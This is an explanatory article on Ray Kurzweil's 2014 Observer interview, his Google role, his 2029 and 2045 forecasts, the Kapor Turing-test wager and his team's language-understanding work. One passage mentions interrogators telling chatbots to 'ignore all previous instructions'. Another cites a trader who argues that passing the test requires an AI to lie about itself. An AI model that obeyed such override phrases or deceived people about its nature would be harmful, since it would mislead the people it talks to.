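# Carole Cadwalladr's 2014 Observer interview with Ray Kurzweil

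## The interview, its background and its reception

In February 2014 the Observer, a British Sunday newspaper, published an interview with the American inventor and author Ray Kurzweil. The interviewer was Carole Cadwalladr, a feature writer and novelist who had written several pieces on where technology might lead. Readers of Kurzweil's books already knew his long-standing forecast that computers would match human intelligence by 2029. He had joined Google more recently, in December 2012. The company had money, computers and data on a scale that few organisations could approach, and it had just bought several robotics and artificial intelligence (AI) companies. This account relies on other writers' reports of the interview, not on the newspaper's text.

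### Kurzweil and his job at Google

Kurzweil, a New Yorker who turned 66 in the month of the interview, studied at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) with Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research. In 1974 he started a company that developed the first software able to recognise printed text in any normal font, and in 1976 he unveiled a machine that used it to read aloud to blind people. Stevie Wonder became the first user of the production model, and his complaints about electronic keyboards later led Kurzweil to make synthesizers. Kurzweil's 1984 K250 could imitate a grand piano, though reviewers doubted the manufacturer's claim that musicians could not tell the two apart. He also wrote books of forecasts with specific dates. *The Age of Intelligent Machines* came out in 1990, *The Age of Spiritual Machines* followed nine years later, and *The Singularity Is Near* appeared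 in 2005.

Kurzweil announced his move to Google on Friday 14 December 2012 and started the following Monday. The announcement, quoted in 9to5Google's *Futurist Ray Kurzweil joins Google* (2012), has the words "as Director of Engineering", without "a" or "the", and journalists worded the title differently. Smith's *Futurist Raymond Kurzweil joins Google* has "a Director of Engineering", and Speech Technology's *Speech Pioneer Ray Kurzweil Joins Google* has "its director of engineering". Another news story was headlined *Famed futurist to direct engineering at Google* (2012).

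Articles differ a good deal in how they describe Kurzweil's job at Google. The mathematician Cathy O'Neil attacked his hiring in *Singularity Institute and Google* (2013), a post on her blog, mathbabe. She joked that Google's staff should read a recent interview with him and then resign, since the company had evidently started hiring "thought leaders" whom nobody could work with. One reader, who described himself as a Google employee, agreed. Another pointed out that Kurzweil was one director among several, with many vice presidents and senior vice presidents above him, and asked how a team of perhaps one or two dozen people could hurt more than 10,000 other engineers. The team size was a guess, but the point about rank seems right. Most of the press overlooked it when the Observer interview appeared, and wrote as though he ran engineering at Google. A later Irish Times headline also overstated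 his rank: *Nanobots will live in our brains in the 2030s, says Google boss*.

Kurzweil's assignment was narrower than any of these titles suggest. He and Larry Page, Google's co-founder, agreed on a one-sentence job description: to bring natural language understanding to Google. Peter Norvig, then the company's director of research, told Speech Technology that Google valued Kurzweil's work on character and speech recognition and his "ambitious, long-term thinking". Kurzweil told the magazine that he would try to improve search and question answering.

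### The Singularity and the law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil predicts that in 2045 people will merge with machine intelligence and their abilities will multiply. He calls this time the Singularity. He has predicted a billion-fold increase, according to "Machines of Loving Grace", Adam Becker's critical chapter on Kurzweil in the book *More Everything Forever* (2025). Becker traces the idea to the mathematician John von Neumann, whose friend Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation about technology accelerating towards "some essential singularity" in human history, and to the British codebreaker and statistician I. J. Good. In 1965 Good argued that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, so each generation would build a cleverer one. He had earlier thought this process would probably start by 1978. The novelist and computer scientist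 Vernor Vinge attached the name "singularity" to Good's argument and popularised it in a 1993 article.

Newspapers in 2014 used "singularity" loosely, sometimes for the moment when computers overtake human brains and sometimes for a convergence of people and machines. The second meaning is closer to Kurzweil's. He predicts that machines will match people in 2029 and that the two will merge in 2045.

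The other part, the law of accelerating returns, is supposed to supply the dates. It is Kurzweil's claim that information technologies improve exponentially, each new method taking over as the last reaches its limit. If some quantity doubles every T years, then after t years it has grown by a factor of

2^(t/T).

The best-known case is Moore's law. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, observed that the number of transistors on a chip was doubling every year, and ten years later he revised the period to two years. Over the fifteen years from the interview to 2029, doubling every two years gives 2^7.5, or about 180-fold growth, while doubling every year gives 2^15, or about 33,000-fold. An error of a factor of two in the doubling time therefore changes the result by a factor of about 180, which matters for any date derived from such a curve.

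In a piece published by the website Edge, Kurzweil called Moore's law the fifth "paradigm" of exponential growth in computing, after electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes and separate transistors. On this view, another technology would continue the trend when chips stopped shrinking. He also believes that the doubling time itself gets shorter, since better computers help engineers design the next ones. In the Computer History Museum's *Ray Kurzweil Interview* (2009), he recalled sharing a computer as a student that filled half a building and cost tens of millions of dollars. By 2009 a mobile phone was a million times cheaper and a thousand times more powerful, a billion-fold gain per dollar, and he expected a second billion-fold gain within 25 years. A billion-fold gain is about thirty doublings, which works out at one every sixteen months over the roughly forty years since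 his student days, and one every ten months over the next 25 years.

The same reasoning lies behind his most quoted line, that the 21st century will bring 20,000 years of progress rather than 100. If the rate of progress doubles every decade, with the first ten years at twice today's rate, the next ten at four times, and the last ten at 1,024 times, the total is 20,460 years of progress at today's rate. The arithmetic is easy to reproduce, but it is much less clear what a "year of progress" would measure.

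The law is weakest where Kurzweil extends it beyond computers to the whole history of technology and of life on Earth. His evidence is a list of milestones that arrive ever closer together. Becker objects that we know less about the distant past, so such a list will have fewer entries further back whatever the true pace of change. He adds that some entries, such as the Industrial Revolution, combine many events, and that the curve would break up if Kurzweil had listed them separately. It is also hard to see how any law could have fixed the dates of the milestones, since an asteroid or a deadlier Black Death could have shifted them by centuries or millions of years.

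The narrow version of Kurzweil's claim, about computing per dollar, has decades of data behind it and has held through several changes of hardware. But Becker calls Moore's law a decision rather than a law of nature, because chip companies kept to it through planning and enormous spending. Moore's law also covers only hardware. Getting from cheap computing to a machine that understands a joke also requires that enough computing will let somebody write or train the right program, and Kurzweil's readers had mainly his judgement to go on for that.

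### His earlier forecasts

Reporters' favourite test of that judgement is chess. In 1990 Kurzweil extrapolated the improvement of chess programs and forecast that a computer would beat the best human player by 2000, according to Becker, or by 1998, according to The Independent's *Robots will be smarter than us all by 2029*, the fullest press report of the Observer interview. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in May 1997, so on either account Kurzweil was right and a little cautious. But playing strength in chess has a long numerical record to extrapolate from, and no such record existed in 2014 for flirting or understanding a novel.

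Armstrong (2013) tested Kurzweil's forecasts more broadly in *Assessing Kurzweil*, dividing the predictions for 2009 in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* into 172 statements. Nine volunteers assessed statements in random order on a five-point scale from true to false, counting a statement as true if it had come true by 2011. Of their 531 assessments, 42% were true or weakly true, 46% were false or weakly false, and the rest were undecided. A second group, which did not use the randomised order, rated 30% true or weakly true and 57% false or weakly false. In his own reviews, Kurzweil had judged 102 of 108 predictions correct on one count and 127 of 147 on another. The Irish Times later repeated the second result as "86 per cent accurate" without mentioning that he had done the marking himself.

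Whether 42% is good depends on how hard the predictions were, and nobody has a satisfactory measure of that. Armstrong thought many of them were specific enough to beat chance easily, and called Kurzweil an acceptable forecaster with very poor self-assessment. But some of the correct predictions were easy. Readers of the post noticed that Kurzweil had forecast "intelligent roads" for long-distance travel, which was false, and then that local roads would remain conventional, which was scored separately as true.

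In 2020 Armstrong repeated the exercise on the book's predictions for 2019, with 34 assessors and 105 statements. The results were clearly worse, with about half of the verdicts "false" and only about a quarter "true" or "weakly true". A commenter on the earlier post suggested that Kurzweil overestimated how fast hardware and biology would change and did better on software, which seems to be the most useful pattern in the record.

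*[Correction: the garbled last sentence above should read: "A commenter on the earlier post found a useful pattern in the record: Kurzweil overestimated how fast hardware and biology would change, and did better on software."]*

If that is right, his forecasts about language deserve more credit than his forecasts about the human body, and the interview had both.

### What he told the Observer

The central claim, as The Independent reported it, was that by 2029 computers would understand human language, learn from experience, joke, flirt and outsmart even the most intelligent people. Kurzweil expected them to pass the Turing test, in which judges converse by text and try to tell a machine from a person. "My views are not radical any more," he told the paper. He placed himself near the median of expert opinion and said that the public had come round to his views after seeing Siri, Apple's voice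 assistant, and Google's self-driving cars.

Other writers reported the 2029 claim differently. In Edie Lush's version, in The Week's *Get ready for Singularity*, computers would gain "consciousness" by that year, which she explained as learning to make their own decisions. In Maureen Dowd's version, in her New York Times column *Silicon Valley Sharknado* (2014), they would match human intelligence. These are very different claims. A machine could match a typical person at most work, the usual meaning of human-level AI, without outsmarting the cleverest people alive, and it could do either without being conscious. Dowd's version is the closest to Kurzweil's long-standing forecast and the fairest to test.

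The Independent reported that Page had talked Kurzweil into "his first actual job" by promising him "Google-scale resources". Kurzweil had used nearly the same phrase when explaining his plans to Speech Technology after he was hired. He also told the Observer that he wanted Google's computers to go beyond Watson, the IBM system that had won the quiz show Jeopardy!, and raised the prospect that many people now alive would never have to die.

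### How readers took it

The Independent's headline uses the verb "warns", although Kurzweil looks forward to all of this. He expects people to become funnier, sexier and better at music. Nothing the newspaper quoted from him is a warning, and its own closing lines are cheerful about robots that flirt. The Observer had also illustrated the interview with a picture of the robot from *The Terminator*, so the alarm may come more from newsroom habit than from anything Kurzweil said. The Independent also wrongly placed his decision to join Google after the company's purchases of Boston Dynamics, a robot maker, and DeepMind, a London AI company. Google bought them in December 2013 and January 2014, a year after he started, and the caption on the newspaper's own photograph correctly dates his appointment to the end of 2012. The mistake makes it look as though Kurzweil joined a robot-building programme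 already under way.

Lush spent much of a week reading about Kurzweil and found it "eye-opening". She cited existing devices in support of his vision, such as a brain implant that let a paralysed woman steer a robot arm to a bottle of coffee. Her examples support the idea that brains and computers can exchange signals, but they have little bearing on whether a computer would think as well as a person by 2029.

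The trade press covered the interview as a story about search engines. Search Engine Land's *Ray Kurzweil’s Job At Google* highlighted the remarks on Watson and told people in the search business that the implications were obvious. Dice, a careers site for technology workers, quoted the same remarks. Its article opens with the same words as *Ray Kurzweil Talks Google's Big Plans For Artificial Intelligence*, a summary by Nerval's Lobster on the discussion site Slashdot, so the two should count as one report.

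The Slashdot summary drew more than 250 comments, and the most developed argument was about immortality. One reader wrote that diarrhoea kills some two million people a year, most of them children, though a cheap solution of salt and sugar can treat it. If the world will not pay for that, the reader asked, who will pay for microscopic medical robots, or for the computer time an uploaded mind would need? Another replied that a mind short of computer time would merely run slowly, probably in the company of other slow minds, while the rich ran fast. This reply still assumes that somebody would keep paying to run the slow minds, which the first reader had doubted.

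Other readers focused on why Kurzweil held his beliefs. One wrote that he was afraid of death, had no religion to comfort him and had made up a story instead. His biography gives this some support. Becker reports that Kurzweil traces his interest in future technology to his father's death in 1970 and hopes to recreate his father with AI. But a motive for believing something is not evidence against it, and another reader objected that everyone is afraid of death.

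Critics complained that Kurzweil had turned Moore's law, an observation about chips, into a "grand unified theory of computing for all time". His defenders answered that he only extended measured trends and that his earlier predictions had been close. Neither side cited Armstrong's scores, which had been public for a year and would have partly supported each.

Readers also disagreed about why Google had hired Kurzweil. One thought the company wanted a "crackpot" to impress other crackpots and improve its image. Another thought it had hired him for the smartest thing he had done rather than the silliest thing he believed. Norvig's statement and the job description favour the second view, although Google could have wanted both publicity and a language engineer. A third reader called the purchase of DeepMind, for a reported $400 million, a "colossal folly". That judgement now looks wrong, since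 DeepMind became the core of the laboratory that builds Google's Gemini models.

Dowd's column appeared in July 2014, nearly five months after the interview. She discussed Kurzweil alongside Elon Musk, who had just spoken of "scary outcomes" from AI, and the computer scientist Jaron Lanier, who doubted that anyone was inventing a brain. She credited the Observer for the remarks on Watson. She also described Kurzweil as running a "Manhattan project" to match human intelligence by 2029, although he was one director working on language and search.

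## Would machines match people by 2029?

The versions of the 2029 forecast that reached readers in 2014 need different kinds of evidence. To test whether a machine can pass as a person in conversation, researchers can have judges exchange text with it and count how often they take it for the human. Testing whether it does human work as well as people is a bigger task. It requires comparisons with ordinary workers across many occupations, because skill at chess or tax law is weak evidence of skill at nursing. There is no agreed test for whether a machine is conscious, in the sense of having experiences at all.

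Kurzweil has tied his forecast most firmly to the Turing test, which judges a computer by its conversation, and he has a bet that computers will pass it. According to *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, AI Impacts' summary of his 2005 book, he expected them to pass by the end of the 2020s and took passing as a sign of intelligence indistinguishable from a person's.

### The wager with Mitchell Kapor

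In 2002 Mitchell Kapor, the founder of the software company Lotus, bet Kurzweil that no computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. The stake is $20,000, according to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014), and goes to a charity of the winner's choice. The Long Now Foundation, an American organisation that promotes long-term thinking, administers the bet.

*A wager on the Turing test* (Kurzweil, 2002) sets out the rules. A committee of three, with one member for each side and one neutral member, picks three judges and three human "foils" whom the judges do not know. Each judge chats by text for two hours with the computer and two hours with each foil, which comes to eight hours per judge and 24 hours in all. The foils and the computer may invent their life histories.

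The computer has to pass two tests. At least two of the three judges must call it human. The judges also rank the four candidates from 1 (least human) to 4 (most human), and the computer's median rank must equal or exceed the median ranks of at least two foils. If the judges could see no difference and ranked at random, the computer would pass the ranking test with probability 9/16, so even a perfect imitator would fail almost half the time. The rules require at least three trials in a session but do not specify how many the computer must pass, which the committee would have to settle before anyone could win. On the ranking test alone, a perfect imitator would pass at least one trial in three about 92% of the time, and all three only about 18% of the time.

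Later in 2014, the makers of Eugene Goostman, a chatbot that posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, announced that it had passed a Turing test. Kurzweil did not claim this as a win for his prediction. He published a transcript of his own chat with the bot, judged its performance inadequate, and predicted a long period of dubious claims.

### The five-minute version

By June 2026 some of the press treated the matter as settled. In *AI has passed the Turing test*, Rao (2026) wrote in The Week that two language models had convinced people that they were human. A language model is a neural network that learns to answer and converse by being trained to predict text.

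The best evidence for such a headline is Jones and Bergen's *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025). The participants were 126 psychology students at the University of California San Diego and 158 paid online workers. In each game, an interrogator used a split screen to exchange messages with a person and a machine for up to five minutes, then picked the one that seemed human. The analysis covered 1,023 games, with a median length of eight messages and 4.2 minutes.

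The four machines were OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and older GPT-4o, Meta's LLaMa-3.1, and ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s. ELIZA was included to check whether the interrogators were paying attention. The table gives the share of games in which the interrogators picked the machine over the person as the human.

| Machine | All games | Students | Online workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 73% | 69% | 76% |
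| LLaMa-3.1 with persona | 56% | 45% | 65% |
| LLaMa-3.1 without persona | 38% | 26% | 47% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 36% | 28% | 42% |
| ELIZA | 23% | 18% | 27% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 21% | 17% | 25% |

The "persona" was a set of written instructions for the model to act as a nerdy, introverted 19-year-old who uses some slang, never ends a sentence with a full stop, mostly answers in fewer than five words and does not know very much.

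Interrogators who could not tell the two apart would have picked the machine as the human half the time. The score of 73% shows that they noticed a difference but drew the wrong conclusion from it, probably because a terse teenager fitted their idea of a human better than the real participants did. A judge who learned this pattern could reverse their choices and identify the machine fairly often.

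Interrogators also rarely challenged the machines. They made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. Those who said something bizarre, or told the witness to ignore all previous instructions, were right most often, but few tried it. The wager's judges would have two hours with each candidate and good reason to try such tricks. A replication used 15-minute conversations, according to UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, but the wager's interviews would still be eight times as long. The whole study, with nearly 500 participants, appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2026.

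The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus stressed this gap in *AI has (sort of) passed the Turing Test*, objecting that fooling many people for a few minutes is a long way from fooling a trained judge for hours. He added that the test measures human gullibility, and that the persona was a set of tricks much like Eugene Goostman's. Jones and Bergen have a partial answer. They say their interrogators compared the machine directly with a real person, so it had to seem more human than that person, which tricks of style alone would not achieve. The claim about style seems too strong, given how often interrogators cited style as their reason. But Marcus's complaint about gullibility applies less well to the wager, whose rules give judges the time he thinks they need.

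Marcus and the experimenters agree on more than the headlines suggest. Bergen told UC San Diego that the test increasingly measures humanlikeness, because everyone knows that AI can answer many questions faster and more accurately than people. In a larger study of imitation, *Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap*, Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues (2026) ran 72,191 tests on 37 AI agents, with tasks ranging from conversation to captioning images. As the title indicates, the gap had narrowed but not closed.

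The wager was still open in autumn 2025, and forecasters disagreed about it. In September, 524 forecasters on a prediction website gave Kurzweil's side 85%, in Metaculus' *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (2020). Late in the year, two versions of the question on another site, listed on Manifold's *Which AI model will first pass the Longbets version*, stood at only 52% and 55%. These odds predate the strongest current models, so they may well be too low. But more capable models would not remove the traders' main worry. One trader pointed out on Manifold's *AGI When?* that nobody will train an AI to lie as thoroughly as the test demands, so Kurzweil could lose by the letter of the bet. The same trader thought Kurzweil might concede for that reason, or Kapor might if he came to believe that machines were clever enough to pass and failed only because their makers had trained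 them to be honest. Because a machine has to hide how much it knows to win, the test is a poor measure of whether machines have caught up with people.

### Where the experts stood

Kurzweil's claim to be near the median of expert opinion is easier to check, because the philosophers Müller and Bostrom had just polled experts. In 2012 and 2013, they asked four groups when a machine would be able to do most human professions at least as well as a typical person (*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, 2016). The median year respondents gave for a 50% chance was 2040, eleven years after Kurzweil's date. Only 170 of 549 people replied (31%), and 72 of the 170 had attended conferences on general AI, whose participants tend to believe in the project. That group's median was also 2040, while the medians of the other groups, including the field's 100 most-cited authors, were between 2048 and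 2050.

Kurzweil's prediction was early, but within the range that experts took seriously. The median year for a 10% chance was 2022. For someone who gave both median answers, a straight line between the two dates puts the chance for 2029 at about one in four.

The poll asked about professions, whereas Kurzweil had bet on the Turing test. Müller and Bostrom summarise an earlier poll that did ask about the test. Its 21 respondents, all at a 2009 conference on general AI, gave 2040 as the year by which machines would have an even chance of passing. Kurzweil had a better case for saying that opinion had moved towards him. At a 2006 conference to mark 50 years of AI research, 41% of those who voted thought that machines would need more than 50 years to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, and another 41% answered "never".

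Later surveys have more responses and a confusing variety of milestones. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) reviewed them for RAND, an American research organisation. Language models wrote most of the report's first draft, and people directed and checked it. In the latest large survey of AI researchers, which Katja Grace and colleagues ran in 2023 and published in 2025, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, compared with 2060 in the 2022 survey. The same researchers gave a median of 2116 for the full automation of all human labour, which also requires employers to put the machines to work. Sarma and colleagues add that the wording of a question can move the answer by 10 to 15 years even when the definition stays the same.

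The 2047 figure is therefore the newest large survey result, but it is three years old, which is a long time in this field. Smaller groups that follow AI full time have moved their forecasts to much earlier dates. In its "Q3.5 Timelines Update" of November 2026, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gave a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. This is a harder milestone than matching a typical worker, and an earlier date than Kurzweil's. These forecasters are few and could share the same errors, but 2029 is no longer the earliest date that informed forecasters give. Kurzweil still held to 2029 in September 2026, according to the Hungarian news site ma.hu's *2045-re milliószorosára nőhet az emberi intelligencia egy neves jövőkutató szerint*.

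### Can anyone put a date on an idea?

Kurzweil's argument for the date covers both hardware and software. For hardware, he relied on the law of accelerating returns. In *The Singularity*, a piece for Edge from when he was 53, he expected that within about twenty years a thousand dollars would buy 20 million billion calculations per second, his estimate for the human brain. He admitted that the software was more controversial, but argued that brain scanning and models of brain regions were also improving exponentially, so engineers could copy the brain's methods within 30 years. He also thought the design was small enough for engineers to manage, because the genome only sets up a brain that then organises itself by learning. The human genome holds about 800 million bytes, which he thought would compress to 23 million, less than Microsoft Word.

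John McCarthy, the computer scientist who coined the term "artificial intelligence", accepted that human-level AI would come but would not predict when. In an exchange on Edge (Sawyer and McCarthy 2002, in *Ray Kurzweil*), he said it needed fundamental conceptual advances, which might take five years or 500. A curve can predict how much computing a dollar will buy, but not when someone will have a new idea. He was also disappointed that Kurzweil was "cheerleading" without working on the technical problems himself, a complaint that applied much less once Kurzweil joined Google.

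Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen made a related case in 2011 with his colleague Mark Greaves. According to AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near*, Allen saw only a few ways to get the software, which were to understand the brain in detail, duplicate a brain, or build something equivalent from scratch. Understanding the brain by 2045 would take a massive acceleration of science, and he saw no sign of one. Kurzweil (2011) complained in *Kurzweil responds* that Allen had borrowed the title of Kurzweil's book without engaging with its arguments, and had cited only a 2001 essay.

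Later events have partly contradicted both men. Neuroscientists have not produced the complete working model of the brain that Kurzweil expected to copy, so Allen was right to doubt that route. But engineers have made much progress by building systems from scratch. Kurzweil deserves some credit here, because he had also written of "self-organizing methods" that would learn much of what they needed, and language models are closer to that than to a copied brain.

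The economist John Quiggin offered a different objection in a 2005 review of Kurzweil's book, which he posted again as John Q (2012), in *Singularity review repost*. Some problems may be like weather forecasting, where each equal step in performance takes a multiplication of computing power. Suppose that performance P grows with the logarithm of computing power C, and C doubles every T years:

P = k log₂ C, and C = 2^(t/T), so P = kt/T.

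Exponential growth in computing then yields only linear progress. This is a stronger objection to Kurzweil's argument than any about the end of Moore's law, because it holds even if computing grows as fast as he predicts. It still does not rule out 2029, since linear progress would also reach human level eventually. The date depends on how fast progress is and how far there is to go, and nobody knew either in 2005.

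Quiggin's other doubt is about the economy. If the price of computation is p and demand is proportional to p^(−ε), total spending is proportional to p^(1−ε). When the elasticity ε is above one, computing takes up a growing share of the economy as it gets cheaper, but when ε is below one, computing becomes almost free and the rest of the economy carries on as before. JW Mason, a commenter on the 2012 post, thought the second outcome had already happened. The value of all the computers in the United States had risen by just 3% from 2001 to 2011, while the official index of their quantity, which counts a faster machine as a larger quantity, had risen by 133%. "Jury's in: no singularity for us," he wrote. The boom in data centres has since made that verdict look hasty.

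In October 2026, Quiggin (2026) posted the review again in *The Singularity has been postponed*, with a subtitle describing superhuman AI, like fusion power, as always 20 years away. Six weeks later, Quiggin (2026) was more guarded in *The singularity and the knife-edge*. He allowed that superintelligent agents might take over the economy, but found it a bit more plausible that AI would transform fields such as coding and mathematics and leave others largely unaffected. He wrote that no one could tell for sure.

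By then, a result in mathematics had given him good reason for caution. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. Alpöge had found it with Claude, the company's AI, guiding the approach at first, though Claude "far outpaced" him near the end. The proof was written in 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Lean's community certified it the next day in "Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis".

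McCarthy's point about scheduling still holds, since nobody had predicted that the proof would come in November 2026. But he assumed that people would have to supply the missing ideas, and a machine has supplied a good part of one that had eluded mathematicians for 167 years. The claim that computers would outsmart the most intelligent people by 2029, which sounded the wildest in 2014, has come true early in at least one demanding field.

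It does not follow that machines can do most jobs. A computer can check a proof line by line, but few occupations allow anything like that. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan stress this difference in "The missing quadrant in responses to AI" (November 2026), which describes a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. They expect AI to keep improving quickly, but think that people and organisations will set the pace of its effects. That argument is more relevant to Quiggin's economy than to Kurzweil's forecast, which was about what machines could do, not how many employers would use them. The chasm is the main problem for his forecast because, if it lasts another three years, machines in 2029 could be far better than people at proofs and programs and still worse than a typical teacher or manager at large parts of the job.

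### Behaviour and consciousness

Lush's version of the forecast, in which computers gain consciousness by 2029, goes further than Kurzweil's own writing. In the Edge piece, Kurzweil predicted that by 2030 machines would seem conscious and would claim to be angry or happy as convincingly as people do. He thought no scientific test could show whether they were conscious, because any consciousness detector would rest on philosophical assumptions, such as that consciousness requires biological neurotransmitters.

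He is right about this, and the San Diego experiment helps explain why conversation cannot settle the question. GPT-4.5 presented itself as a 19-year-old because it was instructed to, and with other instructions it would have denied having any feelings. A language model learns from text in which people constantly report pain and pleasure, so it could produce such reports whether or not it felt anything. Skilled work is no better evidence, because a proof is equally correct whether or not the prover enjoyed finding it. Lacking these abilities doesn't rule out feeling either, since a baby cannot pass a Turing test or hold down a job, and hardly anyone doubts that babies feel pain.

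Getting better evidence would require a theory of which processes produce experience, and then looking inside the machine for them. Scientists and philosophers have not agreed on such a theory, so forecasts rest on judgement. Caviola and Saad (2025), in *Futures with Digital Minds*, asked 67 researchers and forecasters when a computer system would first have subjective experience. The median estimates were a 20% chance by 2030 and a 50% chance by 2050. Of the respondents, 89% thought such a system was unlikely to arrive before AI reached general human ability. Caviola and Saad warn that their sample probably overrepresents people who already found conscious machines plausible or important, so even the 20% may be too high.

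## Teaching computers to understand language

Kurzweil's plan for Google started from a weakness he saw in IBM's Watson. According to Nerval's Lobster, he described Watson as "a pretty weak reader on each page" that had nonetheless read 200 million pages of Wikipedia. He wanted Google's computers to read tens of billions of pages and understand their implications. The Wikipedia figure is a mistake, since the English edition had fewer than five million articles at the time, and 200 million pages was IBM's figure for everything Watson had stored.

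Dowd quoted Kurzweil's example of what Watson missed. If John sold his red Volvo to Mary, Watson did not understand that the car now belonged to her. Dowd wrote that Kurzweil and Google would try to "encode" that information. The verb is Dowd's, and it could mean either that engineers would write such knowledge down or that a computer would learn it from examples.

To write it down, a programmer has to define what a sale is. The record of this one might be:

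sale(seller: John, buyer: Mary, item: car1); car1(make: Volvo, colour: red)

A general rule then supplies what the sentence leaves unsaid:

If sale(s, b, x) happens at time t, then s owns x just before t and b owns x just after t.

With these two lines a program can work out who owns the Volvo and list the steps. But "John let Mary have the Volvo for £3,000" describes a sale without using the word "sold", and "John sold Mary on the Volvo" means only that he talked her into liking it. Each case needs another rule. *Efficient Natural Language Response Suggestion for Smart Reply* (Henderson, Al-Rfou and colleagues, 2017) describes such systems as brittle and limited to the situations their designer imagined. Kurzweil is the paper's last-listed author.

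Google already had explicit facts in its Knowledge Graph, with 800 million concepts and billions of relationships between them, according to insideHPC's *Kurzweil*. The graph was a database, not a neural network as insideHPC also said. It was much closer to the record of the sale above, and it gave a computer no way to read a new sentence about John and Mary.

In *One Half of an Argument* (2001), a reply to an essay by Jaron Lanier, Kurzweil argued that nobody would program human intelligence link by link, as in Cyc, Douglas Lenat's project to write down common sense by hand. By 2012 he favoured combining hand-coded knowledge with learning, which he credited for Watson's success.

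### Layers of pattern recognisers

Kurzweil set out his own design in *How to Create a Mind*, published in November 2012, a month before he announced his move to Google. In it he argues that the neocortex, the outer layer of the brain, consists of about 300 million pattern recognisers of the same general kind, arranged in a hierarchy. Low-level recognisers respond to the strokes of a letter, those above them to letters, and those above them to words. Signals also travel downwards. If a smudge hides the second letter of "Volvo", a word-level recogniser that has matched the other four can signal the level below to look for an "o". Kurzweil thought nearly all human thinking works this way, so an idea such as a sale would also be a pattern, higher in the hierarchy.

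A computer version would begin like a newborn baby and organise itself through repeated exposure to patterns. Kurzweil proposed to build it from hidden Markov models, which infer an unseen sequence, such as the words someone spoke, from a visible one, such as the recorded sound. He would tune it with genetic algorithms, which vary a program's settings and keep the best. He had used both methods successfully in speech recognition and rated them above neural networks.

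The computer scientist Simson Garfinkel objected in a review that nobody could test the theory. Another reviewer, Gary Marcus, said that only its name was new and that programs built on similar lines had often performed poorly. A third, the philosopher Colin McGinn, thought that pattern recognition explained perception but not reasoning or imagination.

Like the book's design, today's language models stack many layers of similar structure and learn from examples. But they are neural networks, the method Kurzweil had played down. Nobody assigns one layer to letters and another to words, and signals pass through the layers in only one direction while a model computes its next word. In 2001 he had also insisted that the brain was "not one big neural net" but hundreds of regions with different designs, yet that phrase fairly describes the systems that worked. Marcus was right to ask for a working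 model before believing the theory. McGinn's objection looks weaker now that systems trained on patterns in text can prove theorems.

### What Kurzweil's team built

The best-known product of Kurzweil's team is a version of Smart Reply, a Google feature that suggests short answers to emails. *Efficient Smart Reply, now for Gmail* (Strope and Kurzweil, 2017) describes how the team redesigned the feature. *Smart Reply* (Kannan, Kurach and colleagues, 2016), which Kurzweil did not co-write, describes the original version, which already helped with 10% of mobile replies in Google's Inbox app. Kurzweil overstated his team's role when he told an audience that it had created Smart Reply, a remark recorded in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Future of Artificial Intelligence and its Impact on Society*.

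The new version chose from a fixed list of common replies. It turned an incoming email into a vector, a list of numbers, by adding up learned vectors for its words and short phrases and passing the total through a small neural network. Another network did the same for each reply. The score for a pair was the dot product of the two vectors, which is the sum of the products of their matching numbers. For an email x and a reply y, with vectors h(x) and h(y), training used the approximation

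P(y | x) ≈ exp(h(x)·h(y)) / Σ exp(h(x)·h(y′)),

where the sum runs over the true reply and the other replies in the same training batch. Training on about 300 million emails and their answers pushed this probability up for the true reply, and so pushed the others down.

Henderson and colleagues then gave the system 100 possible replies to an email, only one of them real. The best version ranked the real reply first 52% of the time, against 1% for a random choice. With live users, an early version got 67% as many clicks per suggestion as the 2016 system, because it tended to suggest long, specific replies. A bonus for common phrases raised that to 88%, and better training data and a richer network raised it to 104%. The final system took about a hundredth of the time the 2016 system did.

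According to the paper, its hierarchy came from Kurzweil's book, but it was small. One level scored replies separately against the subject line and the message body, and another combined the scores.

Suppose John emails a friend that he has sold the red Volvo to Mary. "Congratulations!" would be a good reply, and a system could learn to suggest it from many similar messages without representing who owns the car. Henderson and colleagues wrote that a system shows understanding when it offers useful responses. A Slashdot reader had defended Watson on similar grounds in 2014, pointing out that software helps radiologists find tumours without understanding what it finds. Usefulness is a sensible standard for an email feature, but it is easier to meet than the one Kurzweil had set for Watson. Strope and Kurzweil asked whether their vectors captured a coarse sort of meaning or just patterns of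 syntax. They reported apt replies that shared no keywords with the email, which rules out keyword matching but few other explanations.

A year later the team released a more general tool. Cer, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *Universal Sentence Encoder*, with Kurzweil last of 13 authors, turned any English sentence into a vector of 512 numbers. They compared two sentences by the angle between their vectors u and v:

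sim(u, v) = 1 − arccos(u·v / (|u||v|)) / π.

Vectors pointing the same way score 1, and vectors at right angles score 0.5. On a standard set of sentence pairs, scores from the better of two encoders had a correlation of 0.78 with people's similarity ratings.

A good encoder should place "John sold his red Volvo to Mary" near "Mary bought a red car from John". Separating the first sentence from "Mary sold his red Volvo to John" is harder, because the two have the same seven words and share four of their six pairs of neighbouring words. The simpler encoder averages vectors for words and word pairs before any further processing, so it starts with almost the same input for both. The better one is a transformer, a type of neural network in which the representation of each word depends on all the others and their order, so it has the information to tell buyer from seller. Even so, a similarity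 score does not show who owns the car, and another program would have to extract that from the 512 numbers.

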